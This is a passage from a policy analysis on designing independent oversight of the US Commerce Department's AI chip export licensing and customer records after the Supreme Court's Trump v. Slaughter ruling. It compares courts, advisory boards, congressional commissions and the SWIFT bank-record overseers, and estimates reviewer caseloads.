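The Court didn't say where executive power ends. Roberts accepted that an agency with none of it might be independent. He also accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, but not "foist those agencies upon the President". He left open whether Congress can protect judges on specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, from removal when they don't have life tenure. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for Congress, adds that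 it is also an open question whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, pointed out that the Constitution doesn't mention dismissal and that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision for 90 years. Congress often limits how many members of a commission can come from one party, and she explained that a President can now defeat that safeguard by firing everyone from the other party. By the time of the ruling, the FTC was down to two commissioners.

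### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day, by five votes to four. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before she took office. The Court let her stay while her lawsuit continues. It held that Congress may protect the bank's governors and that the President must give them notice and a chance to respond before dismissing them. It has not decided whether the allegation, if true, would justify dismissing her.

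The majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept largely free of presidential control. Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) interprets the decision as treating the Federal Reserve as a body that doesn't exercise executive power. On that reading, an overseer of BIS could argue that its own work isn't executive either. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) instead suggests that courts may look for a comparable institution from the country's early years.

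The historical reading seems more likely, since the Federal Reserve writes binding rules for banks much as the FTC does for other businesses. That reading would not help a new overseer, because early Congresses gave the President a large role in trade restrictions. In 1794 they let George Washington impose an embargo on his own authority while Congress was away. The early office most like an auditor was probably the Comptroller of the Treasury, who checked the government's accounts. James Madison proposed a fixed term for the comptroller, but according to Roberts, the proposal still let the President end the term early.

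### What an overseer would need to do

A new body that could refuse a license for the Malaysian sale would be deciding what a private exporter may do under ECRA. After *Slaughter*, that is plainly executive power. So is the power to fine a supplier or write the rules on what cloud providers must report.

A power to stop BIS from searching its own customer files is a harder case, because the body would be restraining the government instead of a private company. Its supporters could argue that *Slaughter* was about agencies that act against private parties, but they would probably lose. Deciding whether BIS may use information to enforce ECRA means controlling how the executive branch carries out the law.

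Congress also has to consider what happens if a court strikes down the board members' protection from removal. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Court did not decide in *Slaughter* whether the rest of the FTC's statute survives without that protection. In earlier cases, the Court struck out the unlawful protection and left the agency's powers in place. If it did that to a new board, the President would gain control of a body with access to every customer file at BIS. Congress could guard against this by providing that the board's powers end if a court strikes down the protection. BIS would then have no overseer, but that would be better than giving the White House another way to get the files.

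Congress would find it difficult to repeal a law that created a badly designed board. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that Congress can give away a power by simple majority but may need two thirds of both houses to take it back, because a President who likes the power will veto the repeal.

### An advisory board in the executive branch

Congress could create a board like PCLOB that oversees only export controls. Its members would read BIS's files, question officials and publish what they found, but they couldn't give BIS orders. If the law clearly barred the president from removing members without cause, they would have a better legal case against being fired than PCLOB's members do.

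They might still lose, because a board that sits in the executive branch and advises the President looks rather like an agency that Congress has imposed on the President. Subpoenas would add to the risk, because the Court discussed the FTC's investigations of businesses as an executive activity. A board that gathers facts only for a report has a better argument than the FTC, which could also punish the companies it investigated. Congress could reduce the risk by making the board ask the Attorney General for subpoenas, as PCLOB must, but then the executive branch would decide whether the board saw Nvidia's records.

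Congress can give the board's advice more weight by putting duties on BIS. For example, a law could require BIS to send the board any new customer reporting rule, wait 30 days, and publish an answer to the board's objections before enforcing the rule. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedures that Congress sets for how agencies work. BIS could enforce the rule after 30 days even if the board had said nothing, so a board with no members wouldn't block enforcement.

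The weakness is that BIS could reject every objection in its published answer and carry on. This would embarrass BIS if the board had found that a rule was collecting thousands of names for no purpose, but less so if the objection was on a point few people understood, such as how BIS counts chips in linked data centers. The President could also leave the board's seats empty, as presidents have done with PCLOB's.

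### A commission that works for Congress

The Court's opinion most supports a body that helps Congress. Roberts cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court distinguished between enforcing the law and gathering information to help Congress legislate. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) says *Slaughter* may exempt agencies in the legislative branch. The Court didn't name this exception, but it fits what Roberts wrote about helping Congress.

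The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a useful precedent. Congress created it in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. The two party leaders in each house each choose three of its twelve members, who serve two-year terms. It holds hearings and reports to Congress every year. In 2025 it recommended that Congress combine export controls and sanctions in one agency. The commission can't approve or refuse a license, but the President has no part in choosing its members and no obvious way to replace them.

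A similar commission could watch BIS full time. Congress would have to give its staff security clearances and add it to the exception in ECRA that lets GAO see confidential files. Its members would also need longer terms, because a review of license files can easily take two years. The commission would be better protected than GAO from a President who disliked its work, because the President nominates GAO's head but would not fill vacancies on the commission.

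Congress couldn't give the commission a veto, though. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. Immigration officials allowed him to remain in the United States, but the House of Representatives voted on its own to cancel that decision. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the President to sign or veto. A commission that blocked the Malaysian sale on Congress's behalf would skip both steps.

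Congress had put nearly 300 legislative vetoes into laws over 50 years by the time the Court ended the practice in *Chadha*, as the Supreme Court recalled in *Slaughter*. *Chadha* is also why the AI OVERWATCH Act relies on a joint resolution, which the President can veto, instead of letting a committee stop a chip sale.

*Bowsher v. Synar* would keep a commission whose members Congress picks and replaces from blocking licenses, even if *Chadha*'s rules for making law didn't apply. The commission's defenders might argue that they don't, because refusing a license under ECRA's existing standards means applying the law. But under *Bowsher*, Congress can't give the job of carrying out the law to an official it can remove. GAO can't block licenses for the same reason, since Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general. In *Bowsher*, the comptroller general had to work out budget cuts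 that the President then had to follow, and the Court treated even this as carrying out the law.

Congress tried a related arrangement when it transferred Washington's two main airports to a regional authority. It required the authority to accept a board of nine members of Congress who could veto its major decisions. The Supreme Court struck the board down in 1991 without deciding whether the veto was a legislative or executive power, because Congress's agents couldn't use either kind. A license veto would very likely fail for the same reason.

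This leaves the commission able to gather information and publicize it. If BIS refused to hand over a file, the commission would probably need a congressional committee to issue a subpoena. If BIS ignored the subpoena, the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. The committee could sue instead, but such cases often take years. Congress could put more pressure on BIS by withholding part of its budget until it handed over the file.

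Presidents may also contest who controls an office that works for Congress. Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, whose office is part of the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court allowed her to stay in office while her case continued, but as the Congressional Research Service explains, it did not rule on whether the dismissal was lawful. Perlmutter's office registers copyrights, which affects private parties' rights, so a commission that only wrote reports should be easier to defend.

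Customers might reasonably question whether Congress would keep their information confidential, because the chairman of a House committee published details of Nvidia's and AMD's license applications in November 2026. The law would need to stop the commission from giving customers' names to individual members of Congress except under strict rules, though that would make the commission less useful to the members who fund it.

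### A panel of judges

Federal judges with life tenure have better protection than any commissioner, because the President can't dismiss them. But courts can decide only real cases, so the judges would need specific requests to rule on.

Under the reasoning in *Slaughter*, Congress couldn't avoid that limit by putting judges on an administrative board, because judges are protected from removal by the President only in their role on a court. Early Congresses gave the Chief Justice a seat on the Mint Board, which dealt with coinage, and on the Sinking Fund Commission, which managed government debt. Roberts wrote that the President could have removed the Chief Justice from the two boards but not from the Court. By the same logic, a President could remove a judge from a BIS oversight board.

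Congress could instead create a specialized court whose judges serve fixed terms, like the Tax Court. The Supreme Court left that possibility open, but Sotomayor doubted that the majority could explain why these judges would be different, since it treats decisions by executive agencies as executive power. Members of bodies that mostly hear disputes aren't necessarily protected from dismissal either. In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that the President could dismiss members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The Supreme Court declined to hear a former member's case the day after *Slaughter*, according to DLA Piper.

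Congress could also have judges appoint the overseer. Under a 1978 law, a panel of judges chose independent counsels to investigate senior officials. The essay *A President Unbound* recounts that the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement, including a limit on dismissal, by seven votes to one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Congress could ask a court to appoint someone with a fixed term to approve searches of BIS's customer files. *Slaughter* leaves it unclear whether the President could dismiss that person, but Roberts stressed that even the "lowest officers" must depend on the President, which weakens the case for protection.

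Britain gives judges this work outside the courts. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a government minister signs a warrant for intrusive surveillance, and a judicial commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, has to approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases the commissioner can decide up to three working days later. The commissioners also inspect the agencies' work afterwards. The Prime Minister appoints them for three years, but can't normally dismiss one unless both houses of Parliament agree. The commissioners can therefore block the government and are hard to remove, a combination that *Slaughter* makes very difficult in the United States. British law has no equivalent rule that one elected person must control everyone who uses executive power.

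### A board that needs votes from both parties

Congress could also accept that the President may dismiss the board's members and try to make dismissal less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum and supermajority requirements. With a supermajority requirement, the President's party would need support from someone on the other side if it held only a bare majority of the board.

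Suppose a five-member board can have no more than three members from one party, and BIS needs approval from four members to give customer files to another agency. The President's three allies then need at least one vote from the other party. If the President fires both opposition members, his position gets worse, because only three members remain and BIS can't share any files until the Senate confirms someone new.

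If the law said instead that BIS could share a file whenever the board failed to object, the same two dismissals would leave BIS free to share it. The rule for when the board can't vote therefore matters more than the number of votes. It also answers part of Sotomayor's objection about firing the other party's members, since that tactic works only if the remaining members can still act or their silence counts as approval.

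The President would still have a lot of influence. An opposition member who wants to keep the job may hesitate to vote no. A limit on each party's seats doesn't stop the President from nominating a political independent, or a member of the other party who agrees with the administration. The Senate could reject such a nominee, but it may not want to if the President's party controls it.

A President could also challenge the four-vote rule by arguing that an opposition member's veto over BIS restricts executive power as much as removal protection did. The procedures that the Supreme Court has left alone mostly apply to many agencies, while this one would apply to a single board and have an obvious political purpose. The rule's defenders could respond that the President can still dismiss all five members, and neither side could be confident of winning.

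Even if the rule survives in court, it may work badly. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, allows no more than three members from one party, and needs four votes for most important decisions. Its members have often deadlocked, and in spring 2025 it lost its quorum. A similar board with power over chip licenses could stop all sales to some countries because of a dispute over nominations. Congress should therefore use this design only where a delay does limited harm. An FBI agent waiting for BIS's file on the Shenzhen developer can usually still go to a court for a subpoena or warrant, but an exporter waiting for a license to ship its chips has no such alternative.

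### How overseers check searches of bank records

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, to hand over records of international transfers. Analysts search the records for people with links to terrorism. SWIFT originally kept copies of all the relevant records in the United States. In 2010 it began storing some of them only in Europe, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to keep getting them. The European Parliament rejected the first version. The second took effect in August 2010 with several outside checks.

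The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) gives figures for the three years from December 2018 to November 2021:

| Stage | Who checks | What they can do | Result over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Treasury asks SWIFT for a batch of records | Europol, the EU's police agency | Withhold the confirmation that SWIFT needs before it hands over the data | 33 requests, about two days for each check |
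| An analyst searches the records | Three overseers chosen by SWIFT and one chosen by the European Commission | Ask for more evidence or block the search | 29,807 searches checked, 697 queried, 114 blocked |
| A joint team reviews the program afterwards | European and American officials, including two European data protection authorities | Inspect a sample and recommend changes | 20 searches checked, no breaches found |

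The overseers have offices inside the Treasury. Before running a search, an analyst has to enter information that links it to terrorism. The overseers can watch searches as they happen or review them afterwards, and they checked all of them within one working day. The Treasury doesn't pass on any results until the overseers have finished checking. There are about 40 searches per working day, or ten for each overseer, which is manageable for someone who does nothing else.

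The overseers questioned about one search in 43, so they weren't approving everything automatically. They blocked about one in 260, because the search terms were too broad. The low blocking rate could mean that analysts write careful searches when they know someone will read them, or that the overseers have become too lenient with people they work beside every day. Outsiders can't tell which, because the searches are secret.

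The joint team's sample of 20 searches is too small to settle the matter. If 5 percent of all the searches had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would have contained no breaches about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Finding no breaches in 20 searches is even consistent with a breach rate of nearly 14 percent. The reviewers also couldn't see some of the information in their sample, because it concerned continuing investigations. The daily checks are much stronger evidence than the review.

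Europol has a more obvious conflict of interest. It received almost half of the leads from all the searches, and during the same three years it requested 52 searches itself and forwarded another 456 requests from EU countries. It also never needed to ask the Treasury for more information before confirming a request. The European Commission credits years of improvement in the Treasury's paperwork, which may well be right, but an agency that benefits from the data has a good reason to confirm requests. The overseer of BIS's files should therefore not be an agency that wants to read them.

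The public also doesn't know how much data the Treasury receives through the program. In 2013 Peter Schaar, then Germany's data protection commissioner, complained that a review gave no indication of the amount, according to the digital rights group EDRi. The Treasury was still withholding the figure in 2022, arguing that detailed numbers would show terrorists which kinds of message to avoid. The overseers can keep individual searches narrow, but readers of the published reviews can't judge whether the Treasury collects too much to begin with.

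The Treasury does have to examine that question itself. It regularly studies which message types and countries produce useful leads. After its evaluation for 2019 and 2020, it recommended dropping two message types and three countries or territories, and adding three others. BIS could usefully review the details it asks suppliers to provide in the same way.

### What would carry over to customer records

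Congress could copy the check on searches. An FBI agent who wanted BIS's file on the Shenzhen developer would type in a reason, and an overseer could stop the search before the agent saw any results. BIS would first have to put its customer records in a separate system, as the Treasury does with bank data. Otherwise officials could find the same names in old emails and license applications, which no overseer would be monitoring.

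The law would also need to say what counts as a good reason for a search. A link to terrorism is a fairly narrow test, but BIS has to worry about smuggling, military users and hidden Chinese ownership, so an official could describe almost any search as a check for possible diversion. Congress might allow BIS's own staff to search when working on a pending license or an open investigation, and require anyone else to point to a specific suspected crime or security threat.

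Letting companies choose the overseers would be riskier in the chip trade than at SWIFT. SWIFT's members are banks, which want to keep their customers' transfers confidential, and cloud providers have a similar interest in protecting their own customers. But Nvidia wants BIS to approve its sales, so it has a reason to please BIS rather than argue with it about a customer's privacy. There are also many cloud providers and chip sellers but only one SWIFT, so a single team at BIS would be more practical than a separate overseer for each company.

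The European Union could bargain because the Treasury needed its consent to get the records stored in Europe. The foreign buyers BIS regulates have much less leverage, because they need American chips and the United States can refuse to sell to them. China is unlikely to win the right to place an overseer in the Commerce Department, and the US would have good security reasons to refuse. European governments might have more success if Commerce revived its 2024 proposal and required American cloud providers to report their European customers.

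The agreement also avoids the problem in *Slaughter* in a way that a statute can't easily copy. The President can't fire an overseer appointed by the European Commission, but the United States accepted this arrangement voluntarily and can withdraw. If Congress ordered BIS to obey overseers chosen by private companies, a President could object that people with significant power under federal law must be appointed as the Constitution requires. Congress would then have to make the overseers federal officials, and the President could probably dismiss them.

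These overseers also would not help the Brazilian start-up with the misreported shareholder. They would check whether an official had a proper reason to search its record, not whether the record was true. BIS would have a proper reason if a license application was pending.

### New AI regulators inside Commerce

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three legislative proposals from 2026 that would give the Commerce Department much more power over AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator inside Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

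A regulator inside Commerce would not be an outside check on BIS, since both would belong to the same department. After *Slaughter*, the President could also dismiss the regulator's head at will, whatever protection Congress wrote into the law. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but they would monitor the companies rather than BIS. If one of these proposals advances, Congress could add a reporting commission to it and give that commission authority to examine both the new regulator and BIS.

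## How would each design handle the same caseload and the same disputes?

Approving every BIS license in advance would take about 76 full-time reviewers, on the assumptions below. Reviewing a 5 percent sample would take about ten, and approving BIS's customer reporting programs once a year would take two or three. Extra staff would help least with favoritism, because the favor isn't recorded in the application.

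### The two caseloads

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS describes this as about the same as 2024's average of 60 days. In a July 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee published, critics of BIS compared it with 38 days in 2023 and blamed the bureau's current leadership. Both comparisons are accurate, but together they suggest that most of the slowdown happened before those leaders arrived.

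The average covers only applications that BIS finished. Companies surveyed by the US-China Business Council (2026), a trade group, reported applications that had been pending for one to two years. In a survey of 31 exporters for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent reported average waits of more than 180 days. CSIS, a Washington research group, reached these companies through trade associations that want faster licensing, so their waits were probably longer than most exporters'.

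BIS's licensing side had 218 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO. Since then BIS as a whole has lost 101 people, or 19 percent of its staff. At least 15 of them were licensing officers, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by Transport Topics.

The FISC's caseload is tiny by comparison. It received 352 applications in 2024, not counting the yearly Section 702 certifications, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Of these, 308 were for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The Department of Justice (2026) reported 257 applications in those two categories in 2025, plus three for business records.

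BIS handles about 87 times as many applications as the FISC did in 2024. If the FISC's eleven judges had shared that year's applications equally, each would have had about 32. With BIS's caseload, each would have about 2,770, or 11 every working day, on top of their ordinary cases.

FISC judges use the time they have to scrutinize applications. Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* reports that James Boasberg, who has served on the court, said judges ask, for example, how agents know that the target will use a computer and not the target's wife. He said judges require agencies to change about 20 percent of applications. In 2025 the court modified, partly refused or refused 100 of the 257 surveillance and search applications, or 39 percent.

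National security letters, which don't need a judge's advance approval, are much closer in number to BIS's caseload. The FBI used them to make about 29,200 requests for records in 2025.

### How many reviewers each design needs

The calculation is simple:

Reviewers = applications × share reviewed × hours per application ÷ 1,600

The 1,600 is the number of hours one person can spend on cases in a year, after holidays, leave and training. The hours per application are harder to estimate because, according to GAO, BIS's workload figures don't show how long each task takes. At 1,600 hours each, BIS's 218 licensing-side positions would supply about 349,000 hours a year, or 11 hours per application. Those employees also write rules and answer exporters' questions, so BIS must spend less than that on a typical license.

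Four hours seems reasonable for a second person to read and approve an application. An audit would take longer, perhaps ten hours, because the auditor would also look for emails, check ownership records and ask who else had seen the file.

The estimate for yearly approval assumes four programs: remote-user lists for H200-class sales, ownership checks and periodic reports under the November 2026 rule, foundries' reports on chip designers, and BIS's sharing of all these records with other agencies. It allots 1,000 hours to each, enough for a judge, lawyers, a technical expert and some checking during the year. The number of orders would be similar to the number the FISC issues under Section 702. ODNI, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, counted three such orders in its latest reporting period.

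| Design | Assumptions | Hours a year | Reviewers | If one assumption changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every license | 30,500 applications, 4 hours each | 122,000 | 76 | 191 at 10 hours each |
| Approve reporting programs yearly | 4 programs, 1,000 hours each | 4,000 | 2.5 | 5 at 2,000 hours each |
| Review a 5 percent sample | 1,525 applications, 10 hours each | 15,250 | 9.5 | 19 with a 10 percent sample |
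| Review every refusal | 610 applications, 10 hours each | 6,100 | 4 | 11 if BIS refuses 6 percent |

The last row assumes that BIS still refuses 2 percent of applications, as it did in fiscal year 2023 according to a Reuters story in Marine Link. BIS approved 85 percent that year, so it must have returned about 13 percent without a decision. An overseer that examined only refusals would miss the returned applications, even though they also leave the exporter without a license.

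The number of reviewers needed depends most on the hours spent per application. Approving every license would take 19 reviewers if each application needed only one hour, which is still twice as many as the sample requires. If the number of applications returned to its 2023 level of 37,943, approving every license would take 95 reviewers and the sample would take 12. The yearly approvals would take the same amount of time, since they don't depend on the number of licenses.

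Checking searches of BIS's customer records would also take few people. Even if other agencies searched the records about 7,400 times a year, as often as the FBI searched Section 702 data for information about Americans in 2025, three overseers could keep up by working as fast as the people who check the Treasury's searches of bank records.

Finding experienced people may be harder than finding the money, because the overseer would want the same chip experts and licensing officers that BIS has been losing. If a team of 15 costs about $5 million a year, as in the estimate for PCLOB, 76 reviewers would cost about $25 million and ten about $3 million. By comparison, BIS has asked for $151.9 million to hire 290 agents and expand its staff abroad, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

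### Three invented disputes

A Malaysian data center applies to BIS to bring in 2,000 H200s from a distributor in Taiwan, and names a Singapore software company as its main tenant. BIS refuses because its records show that a company in Shenzhen owns the tenant. The data center replies that the Shenzhen company sold most of its shares in the spring and now holds only 20 percent.

The data center has few ways around the refusal. Splitting the tenant's chips between two linked data centers wouldn't avoid the computing threshold. Going ahead without a license would be worse, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has said it will consider adding foreign companies to the Entity List if they help evade the November rule.

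The researcher's case assumes that Commerce has revived its 2024 proposal on cloud customers and that BIS holds the reports. An American researcher spends a year in Singapore and rents chips from an American cloud provider to train a large model that finds security flaws. The payments come from a Singapore bank, so the provider mistakes the researcher for a foreigner and reports the training to BIS. An FBI agent working on an unrelated trade secrets case then obtains the report.

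Going to BIS lets the agent bypass the provider, which could have objected to a subpoena or a national security letter. The Justice Department has to tell Congress each year how many of these letters the FBI sent, but nobody has to count requests to BIS.

In the third dispute, a chip company has waited seven months for a license to sell H200s to a Chinese cloud provider. The chip company's chief executive gives $5 million to a project the President supports. BIS approves the license a week later, and officials say the timing is a coincidence.

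The way BIS reportedly works now would make such a coincidence hard to investigate. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had insisted on being able to veto nearly every license and had told frustrated companies to call him. Some exporters told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out where their applications stood. None of this is evidence of corruption, and a person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that the closer control had not caused a backlog. But if companies routinely get results by calling the right person, investigators will have trouble telling which calls included a favor.

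### What each remedy could do

The comparison gives each remedy a fairly generous form:

- **Courts:** Congress restores ordinary review of license decisions, and agents need a judge's order to get customer files from BIS.
- **Inspector general and GAO:** They audit 5 percent of applications each year, and BIS must reconsider any decision that they find rested on a factual error.
- **PCLOB:** It has a quorum, and its remit includes BIS's customer information.
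- **New body:** A board in the executive branch can read all of BIS's files, hear complaints, publish its findings and stop other agencies' searches of customer records. The President can dismiss its members.

| Dispute | Remedy | Would it learn of the case, and when? | What could it see? | What could it order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Courts | Yes, when the data center sues | BIS's record, including secret evidence in private | BIS must decide again |
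| Data center | Inspector general and GAO | A 1 in 20 chance, a year or more later, unless the data center complains | BIS's files and emails | Nothing directly, but BIS must reconsider a factual error |
| Data center | PCLOB | Only if someone complains | The tenant's information and how BIS used it | Nothing |
| Data center | New body | Yes, soon after a complaint | All of BIS's files | Nothing |
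| Researcher | Courts | Yes, before the agent gets the report | The agent's request, without the researcher's side | The agent can't have the report |
| Researcher | Inspector general and GAO | Perhaps, from search logs, a year or more later | BIS's logs, and the FBI's files with help from the Justice Department's inspector general | Nothing |
| Researcher | PCLOB | Probably the general practice, but this case only by luck | Records at both BIS and the FBI | Nothing |
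| Researcher | New body | Yes, before the agent sees any results | The report and the agent's stated reason | The search can't go ahead |
| Favor | Courts | Probably never, since a rival would have to find out and sue | BIS's record, which may not mention the gift | BIS must decide again |
| Favor | Inspector general and GAO | A 1 in 20 chance, or after a tip | BIS's emails and the company's records, but little from the White House | Nothing, though they can refer a suspected crime to prosecutors |
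| Favor | PCLOB | No, because it is outside the remit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Favor | New body | After a tip, or if it checks unusual approvals | BIS's files, and White House records only if the President agrees | Nothing |

The results depend largely on who has a reason to complain. The data center knows it was refused a license and has money at stake, so it can sue and show the judge its share register. It might still not get the license, because BIS could correct the ownership record and refuse again over the remaining 20 percent.

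The researcher doesn't know that anything happened, so a remedy works only if someone has to approve the FBI's request first. Even then, the judge or overseer would mainly check the agent's reason and might not notice that the provider had reported an American by mistake.

In the favor case, the company and the officials all benefit from silence, so an investigator has to look without waiting for a complaint. A random sample is a poor way to do this because it would include any one suspicious license only 5 percent of the time. Even if BIS granted ten such licenses in a year, the sample would have about a 60 percent chance of missing all of them (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

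An investigator would do better to examine every license that a political appointee had taken over from the licensing staff. If there were 300 a year, two people could split them and spend ten hours on each. Kessler reportedly has a computer system for checking and blocking licenses, which might provide a list of them. The investigator would still need the company's records and probably the White House's, since the gift wouldn't be in BIS's files.

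A commission that works for Congress would handle the favor case better than the board in the table, because the President couldn't dismiss its members for asking about the gift. But the commission couldn't stop the FBI's search.

### What the reviewing would cost

Advance approval could seriously delay licenses even with careful planning. The FISC's rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants the court to act. If Congress applied the same rule to licenses, and BIS submitted each one only after finishing its own review, the average wait would rise from 62 days to at least 69.

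Understaffing would do more damage. Suppose the reviewing office needed 76 people but had only 62, a shortfall similar to BIS's recent loss of staff. They could finish about 24,800 applications a year, leaving 5,700 waiting after the first year. This backlog would take almost three months to clear, and it would keep growing. More than half of the companies in CSIS's survey said they had already lost business because of licensing delays.

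Reviews after the decision can also slow BIS down. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) expected longer processing times for licenses that BIS must now list in a yearly report to Congress, even though nobody outside the executive branch has to approve them. Officials may take more care with a file if they know someone will read it, which is partly the purpose of the review, and they also have to answer questions. If each file in a 5 percent sample took two hours of a licensing officer's time, the whole sample would occupy about two officers working full time.

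The risk of leaks depends on how many people see the files and how recent the files are. Full approval would let 76 more people read current applications, while a sample would show ten people a small number of cases, most of them finished. CSIS suggests that an oversight body could track whether BIS meets its deadlines without seeing the applications' contents. That would reveal the seven-month wait and sudden approval in the favor case, but it would not reveal the reason for them or help the researcher.

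The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may already review each application, so an overseer that also assessed military risk would largely repeat their work. It should concentrate on how BIS handles customers' information.

An overseer would need access to several computer systems to see the complete file on an application. GAO explains that BIS processes applications in its own unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified Defense Department system. It uses other classified channels for its reports on foreign buyers and for material about disputed applications. If the inspector general, GAO and a new body each drew their own sample, BIS would have to answer three sets of questions. The three overseers could avoid this by sharing one sample and dividing the work.

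A weak overseer could also make a bad program look better than it is. A court that never saw the licenses could approve all four reporting programs every year while BIS granted licenses as favors. Auditors could truthfully report that a random sample showed no favoritism, even though such a sample would usually miss ten corrupt licenses, and officials would probably quote them. Supporters of Section 702 could likewise cite PCLOB's 2026 staff report, although the board had only one member.

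Congress could reduce this risk by requiring each report to state how the overseer chose its files, which records it requested but did not receive, and which kinds of abuse it did not look for. Officials could still quote only the favorable parts, but their critics could cite these disclosures in response.
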